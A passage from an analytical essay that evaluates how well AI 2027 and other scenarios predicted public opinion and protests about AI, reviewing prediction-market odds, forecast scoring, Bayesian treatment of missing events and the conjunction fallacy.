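| AI 2027, slowdown ending | AI is the first thing on voters' minds | Mar 2028 | The economy is | Not due |
| AI 2027, race ending | Displaced workers are happy to be replaced | Mid-2028 | – | Not due |
| Citrini Research | Protesters blockade AI companies for weeks | Mid-2028 | Smaller protests over other issues | Not due |
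| McGuire | AI policy is the top election issue | Nov 2028 | – | Not due |
| De Garis | War over building artilects | After 2050 | – | Not due |

The October 2028 chapter of AI 2027's slowdown ending also describes displaced workers who are happy to be replaced. Many of the later dates depend on the speed of AI progress. AI 2027 describes 2027 as the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, but puts the median estimates somewhat later.

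### Opinion, motive and action

The scenarios have been most accurate about whether people would turn against AI, which was also the easiest thing to predict. General concern about AI was already as high in 2023 as in 2026, so a forecaster who assumed that nothing would change would have done just as well. The rise in AI's importance to voters was harder to foresee. AI 2027 correctly predicted a rise, but most of the rise it predicted has not happened yet.

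The forecasts were partly right about motives. Fear for jobs is more common than fear of extinction, but the largest known protests were about a data centre in Utah and, in London, a pause in AI development.

The most surprising gap in AI 2027 is the lack of local opposition to data centres. AI 2027 estimates that AI will use 2.5% of American power capacity in 2026, enough to affect a great many towns, but it doesn't mention any residents who object. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay also describes a rush to build chip factories without any local opposition. These writers may have focused on what AI can do and paid less attention to where companies would put the buildings.

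The scenarios also omitted harm to children. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) ranked it above job losses as the most politically powerful part of the backlash. It cited a survey in which 90% of women over 50 were concerned about the lack of national standards to protect children from AI. Few parents have protested so far, but a scandal involving children could plausibly bring out people who would never join a march about superintelligence.

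Several writers doubt that fear of extinction can ever draw large crowds. Transformer argues that protests against future superintelligence "can only rally so many people". *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) similarly argues that talking to people directly about the most severe risks won't build the movement that AI safety needs. It suggests that films can raise an issue's profile, as *The Day After* did for nuclear war in 1983. These arguments may be right about crowds of 10,000, but at the sizes seen so far, the narrow message about superintelligence has drawn at least as many people as broader complaints about AI. London's November march for a pause was probably larger than the city's march against Big Tech two weeks later.

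Predictions about what people would do have been the least accurate. In AI 2027, people march in 2026 and then pressure politicians in 2027 and 2028. The march has not happened, and people went to politicians first, through town hearings, ballot measures and state elections. Some of the 2026 races already fit the scenario's picture of candidates competing to be tough on AI companies.

### What reviewers checked

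Most reviews of these scenarios have been about technology and government. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to AI 2027's timelines, reviewed the story a year after publication in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026). It found close parallels to the story in real relations between AI companies and the government. In the story, the government sidelines people sympathetic to AI safety and considers using emergency powers over AI companies. In early 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of its terms, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against it. A judge blocked the designation.

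FutureSearch graded claims in AI 2027 about companies and officials but none about the public, so the verdict that the scenario is coming true doesn't cover marchers or voters. One of the passages it quoted approvingly, on the Defense Department's growing contracts with OpenBrain, comes immediately after the protest in AI 2027. FutureSearch had good reason to leave the protest out, because it wasn't yet due in April 2026.

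One objection to AI 2027 is that its events go too smoothly, without the wars and political accidents that happen in real life. This matters for public opinion because other crises compete with AI for attention. The war with Iran, but not AI, was among American voters' top concerns in October 2026. A possible reply is that AI 2027 depicts one possible future among many, and that any particular war added to it would probably have been wrong too.

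Kokotajlo defends the approach by saying that a detailed story is "way less likely to be true" than a single careful forecast but can prompt questions nobody had thought to ask. He told Collier that the two methods complement each other. In 2021 he challenged anyone who held the story's errors against him to produce an equally detailed one from the same year that had turned out better. This is a reasonable answer to people who mock individual mistakes, but it doesn't explain why the mistakes about the public were worse than those about technology.

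The interview suggests two reasons. Kokotajlo had expected left-leaning companies to keep increasing moderation, but that trend reversed within a few years, while computing power kept growing. He also admitted that he often uses Reddit to find out what people think, though he knows bots could easily mislead him. Even without bots, people who comment online about AI probably care about it far more than the average voter. A forecaster who relies on them could correctly judge that people are angry but still greatly overestimate how many will march.

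## What odds did forecasters give to mass protest, and how did their questions resolve?

People who bet on forecasting websites gave low odds to an AI protest of 10,000 people by the end of 2024 or 2025, and no such protest took place. They gave much higher odds to larger protests by later dates. In December 2025, bettors on one market gave a 74% chance of an anti-AI protest of 100,000 people before 2030. But most of these odds come from a few people betting play money, and some questions are worded so loosely that it is unclear what would count.

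On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out only if an event happens, so a share that costs 20 cents and pays a dollar implies a probability of about 20%. On a forecasting platform, people state their probabilities and the platform combines them, often into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

Nearly all the questions about AI protests are on Manifold, a prediction market that uses a play currency called mana. Anyone can create a market there, and the creator normally writes the resolution criteria and "resolves" the market by deciding the result. Metaculus is a forecasting platform whose users compete on accuracy.

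### Protests of 10,000 people

Manifold's *Will a protest attracting 10,000 participants against AGI development occur before 2025?* covered protests anywhere in the world against artificial general intelligence (AGI). On 30 November 2024 the odds were 5%, and only eight people had traded. One of them had asked GPT-4 for a comparison, and it gave a Black Lives Matter protest that drew tens of thousands to Washington in June 2020. The trader bet on No because they thought an issue as abstract as AGI was unlikely to attract crowds on that scale. AI protests in 2024 drew dozens of people, so the low odds were justified.

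The market's rules overlap, though. It resolves No if no such protest takes place, but N/A, which cancels all bets, if nobody has credibly documented a protest and its size by the deadline. If there is no protest, both conditions are met, and the creator could defend either result. A trader who correctly expected no protest might therefore win nothing.

A second market, Manifold's *Large anti-AI protest in a Western country by EOY2025?*, covered any large protest whose main purpose was to oppose AI. It resolved No on 1 January 2026. About two weeks before the deadline, its probability was still 11%. That looks too high, because a march large enough to count would need weeks of publicity, and nobody seems to have been advertising one. But traders had little reason to correct the price. Someone who staked 89 mana on No would have gained about 11, and the market's most successful trader made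 52 in total. Both gains are small compared with the 1,000 mana that Manifold offers newcomers to start trading.

These two results are weak evidence of the traders' foresight, because both prices date from the last weeks before a deadline, when anyone could see that the protests so far had been tiny.

No platform seems to have asked about the protest in Washington that AI 2027 predicted for late 2026. Metaculus opened a series of questions about the scenario in June 2025. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025), which announced the series, lists its subjects as AI capabilities, rivalry between countries and government oversight. It doesn't mention protest or public opinion, though it invites readers to suggest more questions. The market on Western countries is the closest substitute, but its deadline was a year earlier and it covered more than 30 countries.

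### Protests of 100,000 or more

The market with the most traders is Manifold's *We will see a 100k person anti-AI protest before 2030*. Its probability rose from 48% in April 2025 to 74% that December. A narrower Manifold market, *Will a protest attracting 100,000 participants against AGI development occur before 2030?*, stood at 20% in December. If the chance were the same in each of the four remaining years, the December figures would imply about 29% a year for the first market and 5% for the second.

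Two other Manifold markets concern jobs. *Major protest against automation/AI dev. by 2028?* requires more than 500,000 demonstrators, and *What will the dominant theme(s) of the first AI protest … be?* is about the main theme of the first AI protest of 100,000 people.

| Manifold question | Deadline | Probability | Traders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people protest against AGI development, anywhere | End of 2024 | 5% (30 Nov 2024) | 8 | No such protest |
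| 10,000 people protest against AI in a Western country | End of 2025 | 11% (mid-Dec 2025) | 8 | Resolved No |
| 100,000 people protest against AI | End of 2029 | 48% (Apr 2025), 74% (Dec 2025) | 191 | Open |
| 100,000 people protest against AGI development, anywhere | End of 2029 | 19% (Apr 2025), 20% (Dec 2025) | 10 | Open |
| More than 500,000 people demonstrate against automation or AI | 2028 | 71% (Aug 2025) | 23 | Open |
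| Main theme of the first AI protest of 100,000 people | 8 Jan 2027 | Jobs 45%, surveillance 13%, warfare 9%, extinction 5% | 15 | Open, N/A if there is no such protest |

Any protest against AGI development is also an anti-AI protest, so the narrower market should have the lower price, as it does. Taken literally, the gap of 54 percentage points is the chance that 100,000 people will march against AI over something else, such as unemployment, while no march that large targets AGI. One commenter on the AGI market (Manifold) argued that it is hard to get 100,000 people to protest even a war, that a technical problem would attract fewer, and that a riot after an economic shock was more likely.

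The prices don't support such a precise reading. The broad market gained 26 points between April and December 2025, but only four new people traded in it. The AGI market gained one trader and one point. If mass protest against AI had become much more likely, the chance of a protest against AGI should have risen noticeably too. It is more likely that a few people moved the broad market's price and hardly anyone was looking at the AGI market.

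The market on 500,000 people is even harder to believe. Its price of 71% for a demonstration by 2028 is almost the same as the 74% for a protest of 100,000 by 2030. If both were right, a march of 100,000 people against AI by 2030 would nearly always mean that half a million also demonstrate by 2028. Loose rules may explain some of this, since the market can also resolve Yes if the number of demonstrators "appears to be massive" relative to a country's population, which the creator would have to judge.

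A trader asked whether the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike counted. The market's creator answered that the market isn't retroactive, that the strike was mainly about pay, and that an American protest would need more than 500,000 people. But the creator added that something similar to the strike "with more people" would be enough. The strike involved about 11,500 writers, so the second answer could imply a much lower threshold than the first.

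In the market on themes, traders rate jobs nine times as likely as extinction to be the theme of a large protest. The market resolves N/A and returns traders' mana if nobody holds a protest of 100,000 people by 8 January 2027, so the prices apply only to a world in which one happened unusually early. A sudden wave of layoffs might well be the most likely cause of such an early protest, while gradual growth in the movement against superintelligence would mostly produce a big march after the deadline, if at all. The prices are therefore poor evidence of what a march in 2029 would be about. With the deadline a month away, the market will almost certainly resolve N/A.

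For 2029, the median forecast from 47 Metaculus forecasters was five major American strikes with generative AI as a main reason. That question appears alongside *How many people will participate in US strikes beginning August 2025?* (ADQ, 2025), for which the crowd forecast 19,700 participants and the actual number was 6,749. One month of strikes is a small sample, and forecasts for 2029 are bound to be less certain than forecasts for the following month.

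### How much weight the prices deserve

Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, written by a user with a streak of about 400 days on the site, calls Manifold "a weird form of social media". Both may be right, since the site's average can be good even if its markets with little trading are bad. Most of the markets on AI protests have very little trading. Traders had exchanged only 373 mana on whether 10,000 people would protest in a Western country.

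Real-money markets can attract much more interest. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counted 2,821 markets on the sites Kalshi and Polymarket about risks such as wars and bank failures, with a median of $82,000 traded per market.

The long deadlines are another problem. Someone who bets against the 74% price because it seems far too high may have to wait until 2030 to be paid, in a currency that buys very little. People who like the idea of a huge protest, or are sure one is coming, have less reason to be put off by the wait. The market with 191 traders deserves more attention than the one with ten, but both prices are closer to a poll of interested people than to a careful estimate. Both also predate all the marches of 2026.

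### Forecasts of public attention

AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast developments in 2025. For one question, they estimated what percentage of Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year. The median forecast was 2%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results. The true figure was 0.625%.

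Both figures are small, but the forecasters greatly overestimated the growth. They expected the share to more than quadruple from about 0.45%, but it grew by roughly two-fifths. Some who forecast more than 5% had expected job losses and fears about AI safety to move the issue up the list.

Most of the forecasters came from AI Digest's newsletter readers and X followers. Half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Yet they forecast the results of several technical tests accurately and underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by almost half. Their error about the public therefore seems to come from something more specific than a tendency to exaggerate everything about AI, perhaps an assumption that other people would come to find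 AI as important as they did.

The measure is crude. According to Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement as the US's most important problem*, a market that copied the survey question, the answer was the average of the last four months of Gallup polls. A typical Gallup poll interviews about 1,000 adults, so 0.625% is about six people per poll. The category also includes worries about technology other than AI. Only three people traded in this market, which gave a 34% chance of a figure above 2%.

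AI Digest also ran a survey for 2026, whose year-end forecasts nobody can fully score until the year is over.

Another market, Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?*, needed at least 13% of Americans to tell Gallup in 2026 that AI does more good than harm, up from 12% in 2025. In December 2025, traders put the chance of this at 33%. Gallup (2026) has since found that Americans, especially young adults, view AI less favourably than before, which suggests that the market will resolve No and that traders were right to expect AI to stay unpopular. The survey's forecasters were wrong to expect that many more people would put technology at the top of their list.

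In February 2025, 72 forecasters gave a median date of 2 March 2026 in Metaculus' *When will concern about artificial intelligence go mainstream in the United States?* (2023). By July the median had moved to 26 April 2026, with a quarter of the probability on dates after early October 2027. The forecasters may have had no new information, since the predicted date naturally moves later as months pass without the event. Whether they were right depends on the measure of concern. Worry about AI was already widespread in 2023, but few voters treated AI as a priority even in November 2026.

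### Data centres and the 2026 elections

The annual State of AI Report predicted that local opposition to data centres would spread widely across the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. The 2026 edition graded this prediction "partial", according to State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*. Opposition had become a major campaign issue and critics of data centres had won primaries, but the edition came out before the November vote.

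The first half of the prediction was clearly right. Fortune (2026) reported that even in Texas, Governor Greg Abbott introduced stricter rules for data centres during a close race for re-election. Opponents also won nearly all the local ballot measures, but the second half of the prediction was about elections for office, where the effect is still unclear. "Partial" therefore remains a fair grade.

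A grade like this is less informative than a resolved market because the writers gave no probability, so they might have been 55% or 95% confident. Of their 69 graded forecasts since 2018, about half (33) were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. Those forecasts cover all kinds of AI news, so the record doesn't show how well the writers predict public behaviour.

ACLED, which collects data on protests and political violence, also predicted that demonstrations over data centres would "likely increase" before the midterms. It correctly saw that local concerns were driving the protests, but "likely increase" doesn't specify by how much.

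### A No despite millions of protesters

On 2 May 2025, Metaculus asked 71 forecasters about protests in the United States on any subject. Its question, *Will the Global Protest Tracker report any protests in the United States* (2025), set a threshold of 10,000 people and a deadline of 1 July. The forecasters, who could include bots, put the chance at 75%. The question resolved No, even though between 2 and 4.8 million people joined the first "No Kings" protests on 14 June, by the Crowd Counting Consortium's estimate in Waging Nonviolence's *New data shows No Kings was one of the largest days of protest* (2025).

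The result depended on the tracker, the Carnegie Endowment think tank's database of major protests. According to a copy of the rules posted by enjeeneer (2026), the tracker had to report an American protest of at least 10,000 people that started after the question opened and before 1 July. Metaculus resolved the question on 2 July, less than three weeks after the protests.

Most likely, the tracker hadn't added them yet. Manifold's *In what countries will mass public protests start in 2025?* relied on the same database, and its creator warned that the monthly updates had no consistent schedule. The creator kept that market open until 5 February 2026 to wait for the tracker's December entries. An update covering June could easily have appeared after 2 July.

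Alternatively, Carnegie may have treated "No Kings" as part of an older protest. The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Protest Tracker* dates a protest from the first news report of it, and a single protest can stop and restart over several months. According to Manifold, the tracker had already listed an American protest in its April 2025 update. If the June crowds belonged to that protest, their start date would have been too early to count. Similarly, a South Korean protest that the tracker listed in December 2024 lasted four months and so didn't count as new in March.

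The Manifold market's later history supports the first explanation. Its option for a second American protest in 2025 resolved Yes, and a commenter proposed labelling the third option "July or later". This suggests the second protest had begun by June, in which case it was probably "No Kings".

If so, Metaculus might have reached a different answer by waiting. The detailed rules require the protest to start before 1 July but don't require the tracker to report it by then, although the question's title can be read as setting a deadline for the report. Forecasts are commonly scored by squaring their error, with lower scores being better. A forecast of 75% scores 0.56 if the answer is No and 0.06 if it is Yes, so the forecasters' apparent skill depended mostly on when the database was checked.

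Fifteen forecasters gave a 90% chance of at least 4 million participants in Metaculus' *Will 4 million or more people participate in 'No Kings' rallies* (2025). The question had a clear subject, but it was unclear how to measure turnout. The Crowd Counting Consortium's range runs from below 4 million to above it, so it could support either answer.

### What the AI markets leave open

The tracker would be a bad way to resolve a question about AI protests because it includes only protests against a national government or its policies. A march of 10,000 people on OpenAI's office might not appear in it, even if newspapers agreed on the crowd size.

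The questions about AI protests mostly rely on news reports instead, which leaves other details unsettled. On the market about 100,000 people protesting (Manifold), a commenter asked whether everyone had to gather in one place, whether the lowest, middle or highest attendance estimate would count, whether AI had to be the main complaint, and whether car workers protesting against new robots would qualify. A day of action with 50 people at each of 2,000 sites would be enough if protests in different places can be added together, but if everyone has to be in one city, organisers would need a crowd about a hundred times the size of London's in November 2026.

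Questions about even tiny protests can have this problem. One option in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* was that at least three people would go on hunger strike against AI. In June 2026, a trader asked whether three people in separate strikes would count, and the creator ruled that they all had to be in the same strike. Under that ruling, a repeat of the September 2025 fasts in San Francisco and London would count only if the creator considered them a single strike.

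## How much should a missing protest lower confidence in a forecast?

AI 2027 predicts that an anti-AI protest in Washington will draw 10,000 people by 31 December 2026. If none does, that would be strong evidence against the idea that fear of losing jobs to AI soon leads to large marches, but very weak evidence about how fast AI will improve, which is the scenario's main subject.

### When an absence is evidence

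*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* gives one example in which the saying in its title is badly wrong and one in which it is nearly right. If buses should come every ten minutes and none has come for half an hour, they probably aren't running today. If a suspect doesn't confess, that is only slight evidence of innocence, because guilty people often keep quiet too.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, the rule is:

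*P*(*H* | *E*) / *P*(not *H* | *E*) = [*P*(*H*) / *P*(not *H*)] × [*P*(*E* | *H*) / *P*(*E* | not *H*)]

*H* is the hypothesis, and *E* is the evidence that no large protest took place by the deadline. *P*(*H*) is the probability of *H* before anyone knew about *E*, and *P*(*H* | *E*) is its probability afterwards. The first bracket on the right is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of *E* if *H* is true divided by its probability if *H* is false. A ratio below 1 lowers confidence in *H*, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

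Statisticians call *P*(*E* | *H*) the "likelihood" of the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* warns that this name can confuse people, because *P*(*E* | *H*) is the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, not of the hypothesis itself. A hypothesis can have a high likelihood and still be very improbable.

Nobody has reported a large protest, which isn't quite the same as there having been none. The difference matters in paleontology, where failing to find an intermediate between two species is only weak evidence that none existed, because most animals leave no fossils. But a crowd of 10,000 in Washington would be very unlikely to go unreported.

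### Three worked examples

The probabilities in these examples are illustrative.

Suppose a large protest by the deadline is 90% likely under one theory of the public and 5% likely under its rivals. Someone who gives the theory a 50% chance starts with odds of 1. If no protest happens, that outcome was 10% likely under the theory and 95% likely under its rivals, so the likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.11. The odds fall to about 0.11, and confidence in the theory falls from 50% to about 10%.

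If the theory had made a protest only 40% likely, the ratio would be 0.60 / 0.95, or 0.63, and confidence would fall from 50% to about 39%. A reasonable person could still hold the theory.

The third example is about AI timelines, meaning how soon AI will match or exceed human ability. Short timelines might mean that AI is already frightening more people, so this example assumes that the chance of no protest is 85% if timelines are short and 95% if they are long. The ratio is 0.89, so someone who gave short timelines a 30% chance should lower it only to about 28%. Even that drop is probably too large, because people can observe AI's progress directly. Once they know what the latest models can do, they learn almost nothing more about the technology from the absence of a protest.

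In the first example, the drop in confidence depends much more on how likely a protest was under the theory than on how likely it was under the rivals. If a protest had been 30% likely under the rivals instead of 5%, confidence would still have fallen to about 13%. But if it had been 70% likely under the theory instead of 90%, confidence would have fallen only to 24%.

Theories of the public rarely come with such a figure, and two people can reasonably supply different ones. The philosopher Michael Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, thinks this problem is common with absences. He interprets the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as a claim that an absence is typically not *objective* evidence, because the probabilities needed to weigh it have no objective basis. His warning applies to the exact percentages above. But a missing protest still lowers confidence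 in any theory that strongly predicted one, whichever sensible numbers are used.

The absence of large protests most weakens the theory that widespread fear for jobs soon brings out large crowds. By June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, yet large protests hadn't followed. Their absence lowers confidence much less in the narrower theory that people march once they fear for their *own* jobs, because only about a quarter of workers had that fear. It hardly affects the claim that AI is unpopular, because polls measure that directly.

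The absence of an event can also make a theory less likely even when the theory allows for it. In 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, argued that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was a reason for suspicion, because it might be lulling the country into a false sense of security. In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that saboteurs might well wait, but that an absence of sabotage is even more likely if there are no saboteurs.

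The absence of a large protest is compatible with a hidden crowd of people willing to march, but it is not evidence for one. In Granovetter's threshold model, such a crowd can be huge and still not protest, because everyone is waiting for others to march first. Suppose this theory makes the absence of a large protest 80% likely, while a rival theory, that very few people would ever march, makes it 99% likely. Someone who thought the two theories equally probable before seeing that no large protest had occurred should now give the hidden crowd a probability of about 45%.

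### Why a scenario's details are not separate forecasts

A scenario writer describes one path among many, unlike someone who publishes separate forecasts, each of which is a claim about what will happen. The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. Each event in the story therefore assumes the events before it.

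If a story contains five independent details, each 70% likely, the chance that all five hold is 0.7^5, or about 17%. An author who judged every probability perfectly would still get at least one detail wrong about 83% of the time, so one mistake is poor evidence that the author is bad at forecasting.

Manifold's prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gives a more realistic example. Traders could bet on details of the scenario separately. Prices for five of them ranged from 9%, for China nationalising its AI research, to 70%, for the leading company's revenue. If the five were independent, the chance of all of them coming true would be about 0.5%.

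Details in a story usually aren't independent. Job losses, for instance, make a protest about jobs more likely. If five details each have a 70% chance, the chance of getting all five right is about 17% if they are independent and 70% if they always come true or fail together. For most coherent stories with five such details, the chance is probably somewhere in between.

Picking the most likely next event at each step doesn't necessarily produce the most likely story. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI causes mass layoffs, that layoffs would lead to a protest, a strike or a new law with equal probability, and that without layoffs nothing much happens. A writer who goes step by step will include the layoffs and then choose one of the three reactions, which gives a story with a 20% chance of coming true, while the uneventful story has a 40% chance. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* makes the related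 criticism that imagining the most plausible next step leads to the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do.

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested thinking of AI 2027 as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", which leaves about a one in five chance of events going at least that fast. If a Washington protest was 50% likely in a world that fast and 10% likely in a slower one, its overall probability would be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 18%. So an author could include the protest while believing that it probably wouldn't happen. This defence is weaker for a protest in 2026 than for later events, because in the story AI's effects on the world only start to compound in 2027.

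Some forecasts combine several claims, like the State of AI Report's two-part prediction about data centres, which earned only partial credit. A reader can't fairly treat AI 2027 as one long forecast of this kind, because nobody, including its authors, expected every sentence to come true.

### Why detail is persuasive anyway

People often find a story more believable when a detail is added, even though the detail can't make it more probable. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called one form of this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They described a woman named Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and had been deeply concerned about discrimination as a student. When they asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second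 answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

In July 1982 they also questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Students made a similar mistake about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. They gave a 2.2% chance to such a flood somewhere in North America, but 3.1% when asked about one caused by an earthquake in California.

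Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a plausible cause draws people towards an easier question. Judging how likely a diplomatic break would be *after* an invasion is easier than judging the chance of both, and the higher answer raises people's estimate of the latter. Another of their experiments supports this. When asked whether a man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, 58% of people chose the second. Only 29% made the same mistake when the man over 55 was a different, unrelated person.

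The protest in AI 2027 has the same structure. The critic Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, called the story "undeniably vivid" and compared some of its flourishes to a thriller, but the line about the protest is plain. It seems believable because it follows the fear that AI will take people's jobs. A reader can easily judge how likely a protest would be given that fear, and forget to ask how likely the whole situation is.

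Later experiments suggest that the fallacy is less universal than the first ones implied. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that significantly fewer people committed the fallacy when they had a small financial incentive to answer correctly, and far fewer when they could discuss the question in groups of three. In a replication with 1,032 participants, Leung, Wong and colleagues found the fallacy for Linda but not for a second character, James.

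Some critics also argue that people misread the Linda question, for example by taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. But as Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, such a misreading can't explain the forecasters' answers. Each group of forecasters saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean "suspension but no invasion".

However, the experiment with forecasters doesn't show which estimate was wrong. The mention of Poland may have reminded people of a danger that the other group had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was too low. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

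One remedy is to think in whole numbers. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate percentages in a survey of men's health, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. When they asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25% made this mistake. Readers of AI 2027 could imagine 100 versions of 2026 and count how many include a large protest in Washington, then how many of those also include the chapter's other events.

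### What a stated probability allows

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau devised the usual method of scoring forecasts by their squared error. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives a 30% chance to an event that fails to happen scores 0.3², or 0.09. If it does happen, they score 0.49. (The formula in Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, adds up the errors for both outcomes, which doubles these figures.)

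Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 30% likely can expect to score 0.21 on average by saying so. If they say 10% to look more confident, their expected score rises to 0.25, and if they say 0% it rises to 0.30.

AI 2027 gives no probability for the protest, so readers have to guess the intended probability before they can score the miss. If they treat the prediction as certain, it gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. If they assume 90%, it gets 0.81, and if they assume 18%, it gets only 0.03. Supporters can choose a low number after the event and critics a high one, and neither side can show that the other is wrong.

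Meteorologists have complained for decades about forecasts that leave out uncertainty. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes a 1993 paper in which Murphy argued that this omission generally causes "the largest possible reduction in quality and value".

Even with a probability, one score would be weak evidence of the authors' skill, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Scores become useful when averaged over many forecasts. If someone gives 30% to each of ten events and three of them happen, their average score is 0.21. Someone who was certain that all ten would happen scores 0.70. A count of hits gives both three out of ten. The State of AI Report's hit rate of about half would likewise be impressive if it had predicted unlikely events but poor if it had predicted near-certain ones.

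### Should hits count if misses don't?

A critic could reply that these excuses are too convenient. Supporters who dismiss a scenario's wrong details as illustration shouldn't treat its correct details as proof of foresight.

The AI Futures Project can hardly dismiss the protest in AI 2027 as a decorative detail, because it has used other details as evidence in its favour. AI 2027's introduction mentions the successes of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, states that "our goal is predictive accuracy", and says that concrete predictions make it possible to find out later who was right. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the story with the real events of 2025 almost sentence by sentence. It finds that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and uses this to work out later dates for the arrival of superintelligence.

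To their credit, they counted misses as well as hits, acknowledging for example that OpenAI's valuation was well behind the story's and that the race between companies was closer than they had predicted. But none of the measures they planned to follow in 2026 concerned public opinion or protest. Leaving these out is reasonable for estimating the speed of AI progress, since a missing protest is such weak evidence of it, but it means the scenario's claims about the public go ungraded.

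An independent project is less even-handed because it had no category for failed predictions. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* sorted 53 predictions into six categories in April 2026 and rated 27 of them as confirmed, ahead or on track. The other categories were "behind", "emerging" and "not yet testable", so the protest could never be rated worse than "behind", even if it never happened.

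Bayes' rule partly supports the critic. The table shows how the three examples above would have changed if a large protest had happened.

| Hypothesis | Before | After no protest | After a protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory that made a protest 90% likely | 50% | 10% | 95% |
| Theory that made a protest 40% likely | 50% | 39% | 89% |
| Short AI timelines | 30% | 28% | 56% |

If a protest would raise confidence in a hypothesis, its absence has to lower it. Anyone who would have treated a march of 10,000 as a sign that AI 2027 was on track therefore has to lose some confidence when the march doesn't happen. But the gain and the loss don't have to be equal. In the last row, a protest would add 26 percentage points, while its absence subtracts only two. The loss is small because a protest was unlikely whether timelines were short or long, with an overall chance of 8%. Allowing for rounding,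 an 8% chance of gaining 26 points balances a 92% chance of losing two.

So the critic is right that misses must count, but would be wrong to demand that every miss lower confidence as much as a hit would have raised it. The same reasoning limits how much easy hits should raise confidence. The AI Futures Project admitted that its description of how companies train AI models was already true when it published the story. *Checking in on AI-2027* called the predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated", but AI 2027 had made them only a few months earlier. Fear of job losses was also common before AI 2027 came out. Rival forecasters would have made the same predictions, so the likelihood ratio for these hits is close to 1.

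A forecast deserves more credit for correct predictions that other forecasters doubted. In 2025, forecasters at FutureSearch thought the AI 2027 scenario was far-fetched, but a year later they found many of its specific predictions "scarily close" to reality. Its prediction of a large protest was also bold, since no AI protest had drawn more than a few dozen people when AI 2027 came out. AI 2027 would have earned a lot of credit for understanding the public if that prediction had come true, so it should lose some because the prediction failed.

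A missing protest shouldn't lower confidence in a forecast so much that writers stop making predictions anyone can check. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". Tversky and Kahneman similarly observed that a hypothesis has to risk refutation to be valuable, although it loses value if refutation is almost certain. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% is more likely to fail than one of 3% to 12%, but it is more useful. A prediction that there would be some protests against AI in 2026 would have been safe but uninformative.

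## When is "not yet" a fair defence of a forecast?

A forecaster can fairly say that a missing event is late only if something that should cause it is also late, and if they give a new deadline. This defence would be weak for the 10,000-person protest that AI 2027 predicted in Washington by 31 December 2026. AI progress was behind the scenario's schedule in 2025, but its authors now think progress has sped up sharply, and by June 2026 many people already feared for their jobs, as people do in the scenario.

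The AI Futures Project hasn't had to defend the prediction yet, because the deadline is still 25 days away. Its members may not want to say "not yet" at all. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, explained that they aimed for the most likely outcome on the big questions, such as when AI would become superhuman, and then filled in details they knew were each unlikely. If the protest was one of those details, its absence needs little explanation. But someone who gives this explanation can't also say the protest is merely late, because that would mean they still expect it.

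### How experts defend failed forecasts

Between the mid-1980s and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They typically assigned probabilities to three outcomes, such as more of something, less of it or no change. Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

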